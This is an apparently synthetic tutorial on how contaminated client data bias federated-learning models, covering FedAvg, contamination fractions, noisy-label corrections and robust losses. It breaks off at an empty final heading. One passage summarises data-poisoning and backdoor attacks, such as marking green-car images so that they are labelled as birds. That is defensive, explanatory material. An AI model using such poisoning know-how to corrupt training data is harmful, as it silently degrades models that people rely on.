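# Contaminated training data in federated learning: how bad samples shift the learned optimum and what removing them restores

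## Federated learning and the ways client data go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Many devices or institutions (the clients) each train a copy of the model on their own data and send it to a central server, which merges the copies and sends the result out again. The term dates from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which proposed the method for phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too bulky to upload. Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the "Hey Siri" voice classifier, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field. The survey distinguishes two settings. With phones, there are a million to ten billion devices, of which perhaps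 50 to 5,000 take part at any one time. With organisations such as hospitals or banks, there are typically 2 to 100 clients, and most of them take part throughout.

A drawback of federated learning is that nobody sees the whole training set. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, no engineer can inspect the data to find them. The training procedure treats wrong samples the same as correct ones, so the resulting model fits the mixture of both.

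### One round of FedAvg

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Write $w$ for the model's parameters, the list of numbers that training adjusts. The loss $\ell(x, y; w)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ predicts the label $y$ from the input $x$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ samples, and its own loss $F_k(w)$ is the average over them. FedAvg tries to minimise

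$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{client } k} \ell(x_i, y_i; w),$$

where $K$ is the number of clients and $n$ the total number of samples. The weights $n_k/n$ make every sample count once, wherever it sits, so $f$ is the same average loss that one would compute after pooling all the data in one place.

To lower a loss, a client computes its gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient points in the direction of fastest increase, so the client moves the parameters the opposite way. The step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate, sets how far they move.

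1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient and takes one local step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$.
3. The client goes through its data a fixed number of times in this way and returns its final model to the server. With 600 samples, batches of 50 and five passes, that makes 60 local steps.
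4. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by its client's amount of data, and the average becomes $w_{t+1}$.

If every client takes part and each makes a single step on all its data, the averaged model is exactly what one step of gradient descent on the pooled data would give. With more local steps, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with the one-step version. But the extra steps also move each client's model part of the way towards the minimum of that client's own loss before the server averages the models.

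That matters because honest clients' data differ. One person's messages do not resemble the population's, and some people type far more than others. These differences, called heterogeneity, can be large enough to make $F_k$ a very poor guide to $f$, but they are not errors. A hospital that treats unusual patients has perfectly good data, though the updates it sends to the server may be as odd as those from a hospital with a broken scanner.

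None of the four steps checks the samples. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems of a deployed system, but left them outside the scope of their work.

### Measuring how much is bad

Robust statistics has a standard way to describe a dataset with some bad samples in it, due to the statistician Peter Huber. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PROFL*, carry it over to federated learning by giving each client its own version. Client $i$ draws its samples from

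$$P_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)\, D_i + \varepsilon_i\, Q_i .$$

Here $D_i$ is the distribution one wants to learn from and $Q_i$ is the source of the bad samples, which may be anything at all. The number $\varepsilon_i$, between 0 and 1, is the client's contamination fraction. One can picture a biased coin that decides, for each sample, which of the two sources supplies it. Nobody observes the coin. (In the problem that Zheng and colleagues study, $D_i$ also shifts in response to the deployed model, but the definition works just as well when it stays put.)

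The contamination fraction of the whole system is the average over clients, weighted by their data:

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, \varepsilon_i .$$

Suppose one large hospital has 1,000 scans and ninety small ones have 100 each, for 10,000 in total. If the large hospital's labels are all wrong and everyone else's are right, $\varepsilon = 0.1 \times 1 = 10\%$. If instead every hospital gets one label in ten wrong, $\varepsilon$ is again 10%. Counting clients would be misleading, since only one hospital in ninety-one has wrong labels in the first case.

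The two scenarios have the same $\varepsilon$, but deleting the bad data affects them differently. When all of the large hospital's labels are wrong, training includes no correct data from it. If its patients differ from those at other hospitals, deleting its scans leaves no usable examples of such patients. When the errors are spread evenly across hospitals, deletion removes a tenth of each hospital's data, and every kind of patient is still represented.

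Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, put the difference between wholly and partly bad clients into a formula. They take $n$ clients that count equally. An adversary can corrupt all the data of $f$ of them, and $b$ of the $m$ samples held by each client. The excess loss that even the best algorithm cannot rule out is then of the order of

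$$\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n\,\mu} + \frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m\,\mu}.$$

The quantity $\zeta^2$ bounds how much gradients differ between honest clients, $\sigma^2$ bounds how much the gradients of single samples differ within a client, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. With 10% corruption concentrated in whole clients, the first term is $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$; with the same corruption spread evenly across clients, the second is $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that wholly bad clients are worse when data are heterogeneous. This holds only if $\zeta^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2$ by enough to outweigh the constants omitted from the formula, and the first term would vanish if all honest clients had the same data. Both terms are worst-case limits for a well-behaved class of loss functions and do not predict how a particular neural network will behave.

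In the proof, most clients report one value and $f$ of them report a distant one. Those $f$ clients may be corrupt, or they may be honest clients with unusual data, while $f$ of the majority are corrupt. The server receives identical messages in both cases, so any rule it follows must do badly in at least one of them.

### What the bad samples look like

So far we have placed no restriction on $Q_i$. In practice it takes several quite different forms, of which wrong labels are the most studied. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong labels to cheap automatic labelling (a keyword near a web image becomes its label), to annotators who lack the necessary expertise, and to clients who have little reason to take care or mean harm.

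Some label errors are close to random. A tired annotator, for example, might click almost any of the wrong labels. In Huber's terms, $Q_i$ then has the right inputs but scrambled labels. Most experiments on noisy labels create such errors by changing labels in a clean dataset at a chosen rate. Jiang and colleagues consider this far from sufficient and also include a version of CIFAR, a standard image dataset, with labelling mistakes made by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

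Other errors systematically confuse the same two classes. If a shop's keyword rule files every cardigan as a jacket, for example, the wrong labels are consistent, and a model can learn to make the same mistake. To represent errors from the collection process, Jiang and colleagues use Clothing1M, a set of a million images taken from shopping sites and labelled from the surrounding text.

A sample can also have the right label but a damaged input. Avent and colleagues give the examples of low-resolution camera images that the phone scales up and preprocessing bugs that invert pixels or run words together. Zheng and colleagues add sensor failures and transmission errors. A preprocessing bug can be worse than careless labelling because it may affect every sample on every device that runs the same software.

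Finally, someone may flip labels on purpose. The resulting dataset can be indistinguishable from one with an innocent systematic error, but the attacker chooses which classes to swap, and a client that takes part in many rounds can change that choice during training. Some attackers want the model to fail generally. Others plant a backdoor. In the survey's example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds, so that the model later classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. The model's accuracy on everything else stays high, so this contamination is hard to notice even for someone looking for it.

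### Bad data and Byzantine clients

The problems above lie in a client's training data, which is a separate matter from how the client behaves. In data poisoning, as Farhadkhani and colleagues define it, a corrupted client follows the training procedure correctly on data that an adversary has tampered with. A Byzantine client, a term from the study of faults in distributed computing, may send the server arbitrary values. For example, it can multiply its update by a million, or skip training and send a vector built to cancel the other clients' updates. Either malice or a software fault can cause this behaviour.

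A Byzantine client can send any update that poisoned data could produce, so protection against Byzantine clients also covers data poisoning. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, write that clients with very noisy labels can count as Byzantine. The strict definitions work better for sample filtering, which means dropping individual samples that look bad, because a client that follows the protocol will run a filter if the server asks it to, even if its labels are very bad, while a Byzantine client can ignore the request or falsely claim to have complied.

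Avent and colleagues conjectured that Byzantine attacks, which tamper with updates, are provably stronger than data poisoning, though they knew of no formal result. They also pointed out that far more clients may be in a position to poison data. Farhadkhani and colleagues have since proved a result that weighs against the conjecture, at least for the loss functions they consider. When the number of corrupted clients $f$ is safely below half, a good algorithm can keep the lasting error from Byzantine behaviour to the same order as the error that no algorithm can avoid under data poisoning. In the worst case, an adversary who controls only the data can therefore do about as much permanent damage as one who controls the updates. Ordinary labelling mistakes are not chosen by an adversary, and there is no reason to expect them to come near that limit.

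### Why nobody can clean the data centrally

In a data centre, an engineer who suspects a dataset can plot it, look at the outliers and send doubtful samples back for relabelling. Avent and colleagues note that such methods need the clients' data or similar data, so they do not carry over directly to federated learning. Organisations may clean their own records before training, but this is unlikely to happen on phones. If a preprocessing bug inverts a client's images, it can go unseen because the server receives only the model trained on them. An engineer who could look at the images would spot the bug in minutes with ordinary tools.

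The server can still learn a good deal from individual updates, which is a problem for privacy. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe keyboard models in which certain parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can tell which words the user has recently typed. Their remedy, secure aggregation, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

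Secure aggregation hides each client's update with random masks that cancel when the server adds the updates together. Suppose three clients have the updates 7, 12 and 30, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The first and second clients agree on a secret random number, say 25, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The first and third do the same with 60, and the second and third with 33. The server receives 92, 20 and 37, which look random, but their sum is 149, or 49 modulo 100, the same as the sum of the original updates. The full protocol also handles phones that drop out halfway, whose masks would otherwise stay in the total, and it tolerates the loss of up to a third of the users.

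*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a working system that includes secure aggregation as an option. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limits each secure sum to hundreds of users. Within such a group, a server that sees only the total, 49, cannot tell whether the third client's 30 came from good or bad data. Rules that limit the influence of unusual updates, such as taking a median, normally need to compare individual updates. Avent and colleagues mention a way to approximate one such rule with several secure sums, so secure aggregation does not rule out these defences entirely. *CQSA* (2026) still describes it as limiting the server's ability to detect Byzantine behaviour.

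A program can therefore inspect and drop individual samples only on the client. It has access only to local data, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $Q_i$ are unknown, so it will keep some bad samples and discard some good ones, quite possibly rare cases that look like errors. Zheng and colleagues accept this openly. Their filter targets the samples that distort the gradient most and is not meant to find every bad one. The test of this approach is whether training on the samples it keeps leads to the same model as training on clean data.

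## How bad samples move the minimum that training seeks

The clean optimum minimises the average loss on clean data, and the contaminated optimum minimises it on the data clients actually hold. Judging a filter requires knowing the distance between these two models, called the contamination bias. This distance depends only on the two objectives, not on the step size or number of training rounds, and can be derived with calculus.

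### Deriving the contamination bias

Pool all the clients' samples on paper, as the FedAvg objective does. A share $\varepsilon$ comes from the contaminating distribution $Q$ and the rest from the clean distribution $D$. Write $F_D(w)$ for the average loss on $D$ and $F_Q(w)$ for the average loss on $Q$. Training then minimises

$$F_\varepsilon(w) = (1-\varepsilon)\,F_D(w) + \varepsilon\,F_Q(w).$$

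At the clean optimum $w^*$ the loss $F_D$ is at its lowest, so its gradient is zero. Only the bad samples contribute to the mixture's gradient there:

$$\nabla F_\varepsilon(w^*) = \varepsilon\, g_Q, \qquad g_Q = \nabla F_Q(w^*).$$

The vector $g_Q$ is the mean gradient of the bad samples, evaluated at the clean optimum. If $g_Q$ is nonzero, the clean optimum is not a minimum of the mixture loss, and a full gradient step from there moves the model away.

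To find where it ends up, let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at $w^*$. It describes the curvature: moving the parameters by a small $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. The contaminated optimum $w_\varepsilon$ is the point where the mixture's gradient returns to zero, so for small $\varepsilon$ the move must satisfy $\varepsilon g_Q + H\delta \approx 0$. Hence

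$$w_\varepsilon - w^* \approx -\,\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g_Q .$$

*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives the version for a single bad data point by differentiating the zero-gradient condition with respect to $\varepsilon$. Statisticians call this the influence function, and Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, trace the theory to Frank Hampel's 1971 work. They also point out that it is limited because it assumes a vanishingly small share of bad data, while real shares are larger. When $\varepsilon$ is sizeable, the curvature of the bad samples' own loss also matters, and $(1-\varepsilon)H + \varepsilon H_Q$ replaces $H$.

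A bound that holds for any $\varepsilon$ needs one assumption. Suppose that the mixture loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning that along any straight line its slope rises by at least $\mu$ per unit of distance. At $w^*$ the gradient has length $\varepsilon\|g_Q\|$, and at $w_\varepsilon$ it has length zero. The two points therefore cannot be far apart:

$$\|w_\varepsilon - w^*\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\,\|g_Q\|}{\mu}.$$

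### A worked example

Suppose ten clients jointly estimate a single number $w$. Each has 100 readings $z$, and the loss is $\tfrac12 (w-z)^2$. The clean readings have mean 2. Ten of each client's readings are bad, with mean 12.

The mean minimises the average squared loss. It is 2 on clean data and $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 12 = 3$ on the mixture, so the bad readings shift the minimum by 1. The formula gives the same shift. The gradient of a reading's loss is $w - z$, so at $w = 2$ the bad readings have mean gradient $g_Q = 2 - 12 = -10$. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the shift is $-0.1 \times (-10)/1 = 1$. Because this loss is quadratic, the approximation is exact and the bound holds with equality.

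At $w = 3$ the clean readings have a mean gradient of $+1$ and the bad ones $-9$. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, these sum to zero, so training stops there. On clean data alone, the average loss is $\tfrac12 (3-2)^2 = 0.5$ higher at 3 than at 2.

For small $\varepsilon$, the excess clean loss is generally about $\tfrac12 \varepsilon^2\, g_Q^\top H^{-1} g_Q$, so it grows with the square of the contamination fraction. With 5% bad readings instead of 10%, the minimum would move to 2.5 and the excess loss would be 0.125. A filter that caught only half of the bad readings here would therefore remove almost three quarters of the excess loss.

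### What makes the shift large

Apart from the contamination fraction, the shift in the minimum depends partly on the length of $g_Q$, which reflects how large the bad samples' gradients are and how closely their directions agree. The gradients of a hundred wrong samples largely cancel if they point in random directions, but they add up if the samples all repeat the same mistake, such as one from a preprocessing bug or a keyword rule.

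The shift also depends on the curvature of the clean loss. Where that loss is nearly flat, a small gradient moves the minimum a long way. Suppose a linear model with squared loss has one feature that equals 1 for every patient and another that equals 1 for one patient in a hundred and 0 for the rest. The curvature is 1 along the common feature's weight and 0.01 along the rare feature's weight. If the two do not interact, the same $\varepsilon g_Q$ shifts the rare feature's weight a hundred times as far. A small number of bad samples can outweigh the clean ones there because so few clean samples affect that weight.

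Zheng and colleagues bound the effect using the Wasserstein distance $W_1(D,Q)$, the smallest average distance the clean samples must move to turn their distribution into the bad one. If a sample's gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit the sample moves, then $\|g_Q\| \le L\,W_1(D,Q)$. In the worked example $L$ is 1, and if the bad readings are clean ones with 10 added, the distance is 10 and the bound is tight. The bound can also be very loose. If half of the bad readings were $-8$ and half were 12, they would still lie about 10 from the clean ones, but their mean would be 2 and the minimum would not move.

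A different loss can cap the gradient of a distant sample. With the absolute loss $|w - z|$, every reading above $w$ has gradient $-1$, whether it is 12 or 1,200. The minimiser is now the median. If the clean readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the bad ones all lie above them, the minimum moves from 2 to about 2.14 instead of 3. (The small-$\varepsilon$ formula gives 2.125.)

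Klooster and Nielsen prove that under one-sided contamination, the median and the related Huber estimator, which treats small errors as squared and large ones as absolute, stay within bounds but do not converge to the true value. The Tukey estimator does converge, provided that the contaminated share is not too large and the bad values lie far enough away. Its loss is flat beyond a cut-off, so a distant sample has no gradient and is in effect discarded.

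The drawback is that the loss is no longer convex. In the worked example, it has a second, shallower minimum near 12, and gradient descent that started there would stay there. The cut-off also depends on the spread of the clean values, and Klooster and Nielsen show that contamination biases even the standard robust estimates of spread.

### When the minimum stays where it is

If $g_Q = 0$, the mixture's gradient is still zero at the clean optimum, so that point is also the mixture's minimum if the mixture loss is strongly convex. This can happen even when the bad samples look nothing like the clean ones. In regression with squared loss, random errors of mean zero in the recorded outcome leave the optimum in place because their effects on the gradient average to zero. For example, a thermometer whose errors average to zero makes the data noisier without biasing the model, but one that always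 reads ten degrees too high does bias it.

Random errors in the inputs are more harmful. Suppose the outcome is exactly $y = 2x$, $x^2$ averages 1, and a tenth of the samples have noise with mean zero and variance 1 added to $x$. The best-fitting slope falls from 2 to $2/1.1$, or about 1.82, because the noise weakens the association between input and outcome even though it averages zero.

In a federated system the condition has a further catch, because the contamination fraction may differ between clients. Write $a_i$ for client $i$'s share of the data, and let $w^*$ minimise the average of the clients' clean losses with those weights. The gradient of the mixture at $w^*$ is then

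$$\sum_i a_i\,\varepsilon_i\,\big(g_{Q_i} - g_{D_i}\big),$$

where $g_{D_i}$ and $g_{Q_i}$ are the mean gradients of client $i$'s clean and bad samples. If all clients have the same $\varepsilon_i$, the clean terms cancel and $\varepsilon g_Q$ remains. Otherwise they need not cancel, since with heterogeneous data $w^*$ is nobody's own optimum.

For example, two clients might each have 100 readings, with clean means of 0 and 4, so that the joint optimum is 2. If values with mean 2 replace 20 of the second client's readings, the optimum moves to 1.8 because they displace readings near 4. The replacements look harmless because their mean gradient at $w = 2$ is zero. Deleting them moves the optimum slightly further, to 1.78, the mean of the remaining 180 readings. The optimum returns to 2 only if the server still weights the second client as if it had 100 samples.

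### Flipped labels: probabilities and decisions

In classification, the minimum can move without changing the predicted classes. Let $p$ be the true probability that an input belongs to the positive class. Suppose that 30% of positive samples are labelled negative, as would happen at a clinic that misses three in ten tumours, and that negative samples are always labelled correctly. If half of all samples are truly positive, the contamination fraction is 15%.

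In the recorded data, an input with true probability $p$ has a positive label with probability $0.7p$. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, meaning that it is lowest only when the model's output equals the frequency of the labels in the data. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that noisy labels therefore move the minimum to the noisy frequencies. A patient with $p = 0.65$ gets an output of 0.455, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and is classified as healthy. The output reaches 0.5 only when $p = 0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71, so every patient with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.71 is wrongly classified as healthy.

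The general rule comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If positive labels flip at rate $\rho_+$ and negative ones at rate $\rho_-$, with $\rho_+ + \rho_- < 1$, then

$$\tilde p = (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p + \rho_-, \qquad \text{and } \tilde p = \tfrac12 \text{ when } p = \frac{\tfrac12-\rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

If both kinds of label flip at a rate of 20%, a true probability $p$ becomes $0.6p + 0.2$. A true 0.9 becomes 0.74, but a true 0.5 remains 0.5, so the contamination biases the probabilities without moving any input across the decision boundary.

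That protection applies only when the decision threshold is 0.5. After symmetric flips at 20%, no output can fall below 0.2, so a screening programme that calls in everyone whose risk exceeds 0.1 would call in everybody. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the threshold that would correct for the flips. For a clean threshold $t$ and a flip rate $f$, it is $t + f(1-2t)$, which is 0.26 in this example. Computing it requires knowing the flip rate.

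With more than two classes, evenly spread errors are milder still. Suppose there are ten unambiguous classes, and 60% of the labels in each are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine. The right class still accounts for 40% of the labels, and each wrong one for less than 7%. If all mislabeled cardigans are labeled as jackets, however, the decision changes once more than half of the cardigans are mislabeled.

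### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

One response is to choose a loss for which the bad samples have $g_Q = 0$. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss $L$ symmetric if its values over all $k$ possible labels always add up to the same constant $C$, whatever the model's output $f(x)$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(x), i) = C .$$

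Suppose that a label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the same for every input, and that the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $k-1$. The expected loss of a wrongly labelled sample is $(C - L(f(x),y))/(k-1)$, where $y$ is the right label. Its gradient is thus $-1/(k-1)$ times the gradient that the sample would have had with the right label. At the clean optimum the correctly labelled gradients average to zero, so these do too. The whole noisy objective $R^\eta$ turns out to be a flattened and raised copy of the clean one:

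$$R^{\eta}(f) = \Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big) R(f) + \frac{C\eta}{k-1}.$$

Both have the same minimiser as long as the factor in front of $R$ is positive, which for ten classes means that fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

Mean absolute error satisfies the condition. For a classifier that gives probability $u$ to the recorded label, it equals $2 - 2u$, which adds up to $2k-2$ over all $k$ labels. Cross-entropy does not satisfy the condition. Ghosh and colleagues flipped 60% of the training labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on clean test data was 98% with mean absolute error and 59% with cross-entropy.

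This tolerance has drawbacks. Mean absolute error is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely class, so a model trained with it gives no usable estimate of $p$. Its gradient also becomes tiny when the model is confidently wrong, which slows training. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that models trained with symmetric losses usually underfit. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for turning an ordinary loss into a symmetric one.

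Natarajan and colleagues keep the original loss and correct it using the flip rates. For a binary label $y$ and a model output $t$, they replace $\ell(t,y)$ by

$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

For the clinic that misses 30% of tumours, the corrected loss is the ordinary $\ell(t,-1)$ for a recorded negative and $[\ell(t,+1) - 0.3\,\ell(t,-1)]/0.7$ for a recorded positive. A true positive is recorded as positive 70% of the time and as negative 30% of the time, so its expected corrected loss is $\ell(t,+1) - 0.3\,\ell(t,-1) + 0.3\,\ell(t,-1)$, which equals the clean loss $\ell(t,+1)$. The correction therefore restores the clean objective in expectation and removes the contamination bias.

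They also propose a simpler method, which weights the two kinds of mistake differently. With the same flip rates, an error on a recorded positive should have a weight of 0.65 and an error on a recorded negative a weight of 0.35. The boundary on the noisy probability then drops from 0.5 to 0.35, which corresponds to a true $p$ of exactly 0.5.

Both methods require the flip rates, or a way of tuning them. In a federated system, these rates may differ from client to client. *FedEFC* (2025) estimates a separate table of flip probabilities for each client and uses it to correct that client's loss. Its guarantee is approximate, and its accuracy depends on the estimated table, which will probably be poor for a client with few samples.

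### Where the tolerance fails

The theorem for symmetric losses assumes evenly spread errors. Ghosh and colleagues extend it to one-sided errors, but only if the right label remains more common than any particular wrong one, the loss stays within a certain limit, and some model has zero clean loss. They call the zero-loss condition restrictive. The clinic example shows why it is needed. With zero clean loss, every $p$ is 0 or 1, so no patients lie between 0.5 and 0.71, where the decisions go wrong.

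If the error rate varies from input to input and the lowest achievable clean loss is some $r > 0$, Ghosh and colleagues can only guarantee a clean loss below $r/(1 - k\eta_{\max}/(k-1))$, where $k$ is the number of classes and $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest error rate. For two classes and a highest error rate of 40%, this bound is $5r$.

Limited model capacity is another problem. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that symmetric flips below 50% leave the decisions intact for every reasonable classification loss, including cross-entropy, if the model can represent any function. This does not hold for linear models. Long and Servedio (2021) restate their 2010 theorem in *The perils of being unhinged*. For any flip rate between 0 and 50%, and any loss from a broad convex family, there is a set of three points that a straight line separates perfectly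 when the labels are clean. After the flips, the linear model that minimises the loss is wrong half the time on the clean labels.

When 20% of labels are flipped, the best output for every clear positive is 0.8, regardless of its distance from the boundary. A linear model's score grows with that distance, so the model cannot output 0.8 for all of them. The best overall fit is therefore a compromise, which can tilt the boundary.

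van Rooyen and colleagues found a convex loss that escapes the theorem. The unhinged loss is $1 - z$, where $z$ is the model's score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and it is symmetric. Long and Servedio replied with an example in which it does badly even on clean data. Put a quarter of the data at $(1, 0)$, a quarter at about $(0.05, 1)$ and half at $(0.05, -0.1)$, all labelled positive. The weights $(1, 0)$ classify everything correctly. But minimising the unhinged loss gives weights proportional to the average of the points, roughly $(0.29, 0.20)$, and the third point then has a negative score. Half the data are wrong. Flipping labels does not make this any worse, so the loss is noise-tolerant in the formal sense, though not in a useful one for this dataset. On natural data, Long and Servedio acknowledge, it has done reasonably well.

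When label noise differs across clients, it changes how much each client counts in training. With a symmetric loss and two classes, a client that flips labels at rate $f_i$ contributes its clean loss multiplied by $1 - 2f_i$. A client with 40% flips therefore counts a fifth as much as a clean client of the same size. Above 50%, the weight is negative, and training moves the model away from that client's clean optimum. Menon and colleagues derive the same weight for flip rates that vary from input to input. A sufficiently flexible model can fit each kind of input separately, so the weighting doesn't change its decisions. A simpler model must trade one client off against another, and it will favour those with clean labels.

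Label noise can change the best answer even for a flexible model if the clients disagree about similar inputs. Suppose two equally large hospitals see a certain kind of scan, and 40% of hospital A's patients and 80% of hospital B's have the disease. The combined rate is 60%, so the best single answer is positive. Now suppose B flips 40% of its positive labels and 40% of its negative ones. Its rate of positive labels falls to 56%, the combined rate falls to 48%, and the best answer on the recorded data becomes negative. This happens even though neither hospital flips more than half its labels and B flips positives and negatives at the same rate. In the pooled data, positives are flipped at a higher rate than negatives because most of the true positives come from B.

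*FedRG* (2026) models label noise by giving each client its own pattern of label flips, limited to the classes in that client's data. In this model, for example, a hospital that treats only two diseases can only mislabel one as the other.

### Neural networks and memorised labels

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the strong-convexity bound does not apply. The loss also has many minima, and at a given one the matrix $H$ may have no inverse because the loss is flat in some directions. At best, the formula for the shift describes how one minimum moves when a few bad samples are added.

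A weaker guarantee survives under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which Zheng and colleagues use in their analysis. It requires that $\tfrac12\|\nabla F(w)\|^2 \ge \rho\,(F(w) - F_{\min})$ for some $\rho > 0$, so that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Apply this to the clean loss. Wherever the mixture's gradient is zero, the clean gradient is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as long as that of the bad samples, and so

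$$F_D(w_\varepsilon) - F_D(w^*) \le \frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^2 \|\nabla F_Q(w_\varepsilon)\|^2 .$$

For the worked example, the bound gives $\tfrac12 (\tfrac19 \times 9)^2 = 0.5$, which is the exact value. The bound limits the clean loss rather than the distance between parameters. Limiting the loss is arguably better in a network where very different parameters can give the same predictions.

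Memorisation is a larger departure from the theory, which so far has dealt with average losses over a distribution, as if data were unlimited. A real network trains on a finite set, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* cites experiments from 2017 in which several architectures fitted completely random labels on CIFAR-10 and the larger image dataset ImageNet. For an input whose clean probability is 0.9, a network that does this can output almost 1 for whichever label was recorded, right or wrong, instead of settling at 0.74.

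Averaging then no longer protects decisions against symmetric flips. An extreme case is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. With well-separated classes and 20% of labels flipped, it misclassifies about 20% of new inputs, even though the majority label around every input is correct. A model with too little capacity may tilt its boundary, while one with a great deal may fit individual label errors unless the data are plentiful or training stops early.

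Federated training seems to slow the memorisation of wrong labels. In *Learning Locally, Revising Globally*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, once centrally for 200 passes over the data and once with ten clients for 200 rounds. The federated global model memorised at most 30% of the wrong labels, far fewer than the centrally trained model, and its test accuracy did not show the late decline typical of central training. The clients' own models memorised more than the global model, which suggests that averaging dilutes each client's memorisation of its own wrong labels. Memorisation was also slower at noise rates of 50% and 80% and with up to 100 clients, though the experiments used a single random seed.

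Such dilution can help only with errors that differ from client to client. If every client's software labels cardigans as jackets, all the local models learn the same mistake, and averaging preserves it.

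## Why step size, sample size and more rounds leave the bias in place

A smaller step size, more rounds and more data from each client reduce other errors in a federated model, but they leave the contamination bias in place because they treat clean and bad samples equally. The step size multiplies both kinds of gradient, an extra round repeats both, and a larger sample from the same sources contains more of both in the same proportion. None of these changes moves the point where the clean and bad gradients balance, so the learned optimum stays biased.

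### Four parts of the error

Let $w_T$ be the model after $T$ steps, $\bar w_T$ its average over all the randomness in the data and the training, and $w_\infty$ the point where that average eventually settles. The gap between the trained model and the clean optimum then splits exactly into four parts:

$$w_T - w^* = \underbrace{(w_T - \bar w_T)}_{\text{gradient noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar w_T - w_\infty)}_{\text{distance not yet travelled}} + \underbrace{(w_\infty - w_\varepsilon)}_{\text{drift from local steps}} + \underbrace{(w_\varepsilon - w^*)}_{\text{contamination bias}}$$

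More steps bring the model closer to the optimum of the contaminated data. In the running example, where ten clients estimate a mean, the clean readings average 2 and the mixture averages 3. A full gradient step turns $w$ into $w - \eta(w-3)$, so every step multiplies the distance to 3 by $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at 0, the model is at 1.95 after 10 steps and at 2.98 after 50. Its distance to the clean mean of 2 falls almost to zero and then grows toward 1.

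Stopping after ten steps would have given nearly the right answer, but only because of where training started. A model that starts at 10 descends to 3 and never comes near 2. The engineer would need clean test data to know when to stop.

Gradient noise comes partly from the small batches used in each step. A reading drawn at random from the mixture has variance 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 9 from the ten-unit gap between the groups. If each step uses a single reading, the model keeps fluctuating around 3, with a long-run variance of $10\eta/(2-\eta)$. The standard deviation is 0.73 for $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.22 for $\eta = 0.01$. Smaller steps and larger batches both reduce this variance.

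The rest of the noise comes from having a finite dataset. If each reading is bad independently and with the same probability, the mean of 1,000 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the mean of 100,000 readings has one of about 0.01. Both means are centred on 3, so more data narrows the confidence interval around 3 and leaves the true value of 2 further outside it. More data reduces the bias only if it is cleaner than the old data. For example, adding 1,000 clean readings to the original 1,000 would halve the contamination fraction and move the minimum to 2.5.

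Drift arises when clients take several local steps and their losses differ in curvature. The running example has no drift because every client has the same curvature. Suppose two equal clients have the losses $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $\tfrac32(w-8)^2$. The average loss is lowest at 6. With ten local steps per round and $\eta = 0.1$, FedAvg settles at 4.79, because the client with higher curvature almost reaches its own minimum by the end of each round and the other does not. With $\eta = 0.01$ it settles at 5.86, and with one local step per round it settles at exactly 6. All the data here are correct, so a poor result from FedAvg is not by itself evidence of bad samples.

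The last part, $w_\varepsilon - w^*$, contains neither $\eta$ nor $T$, nor the number of local steps or samples.

### A convergence bound with contamination in it

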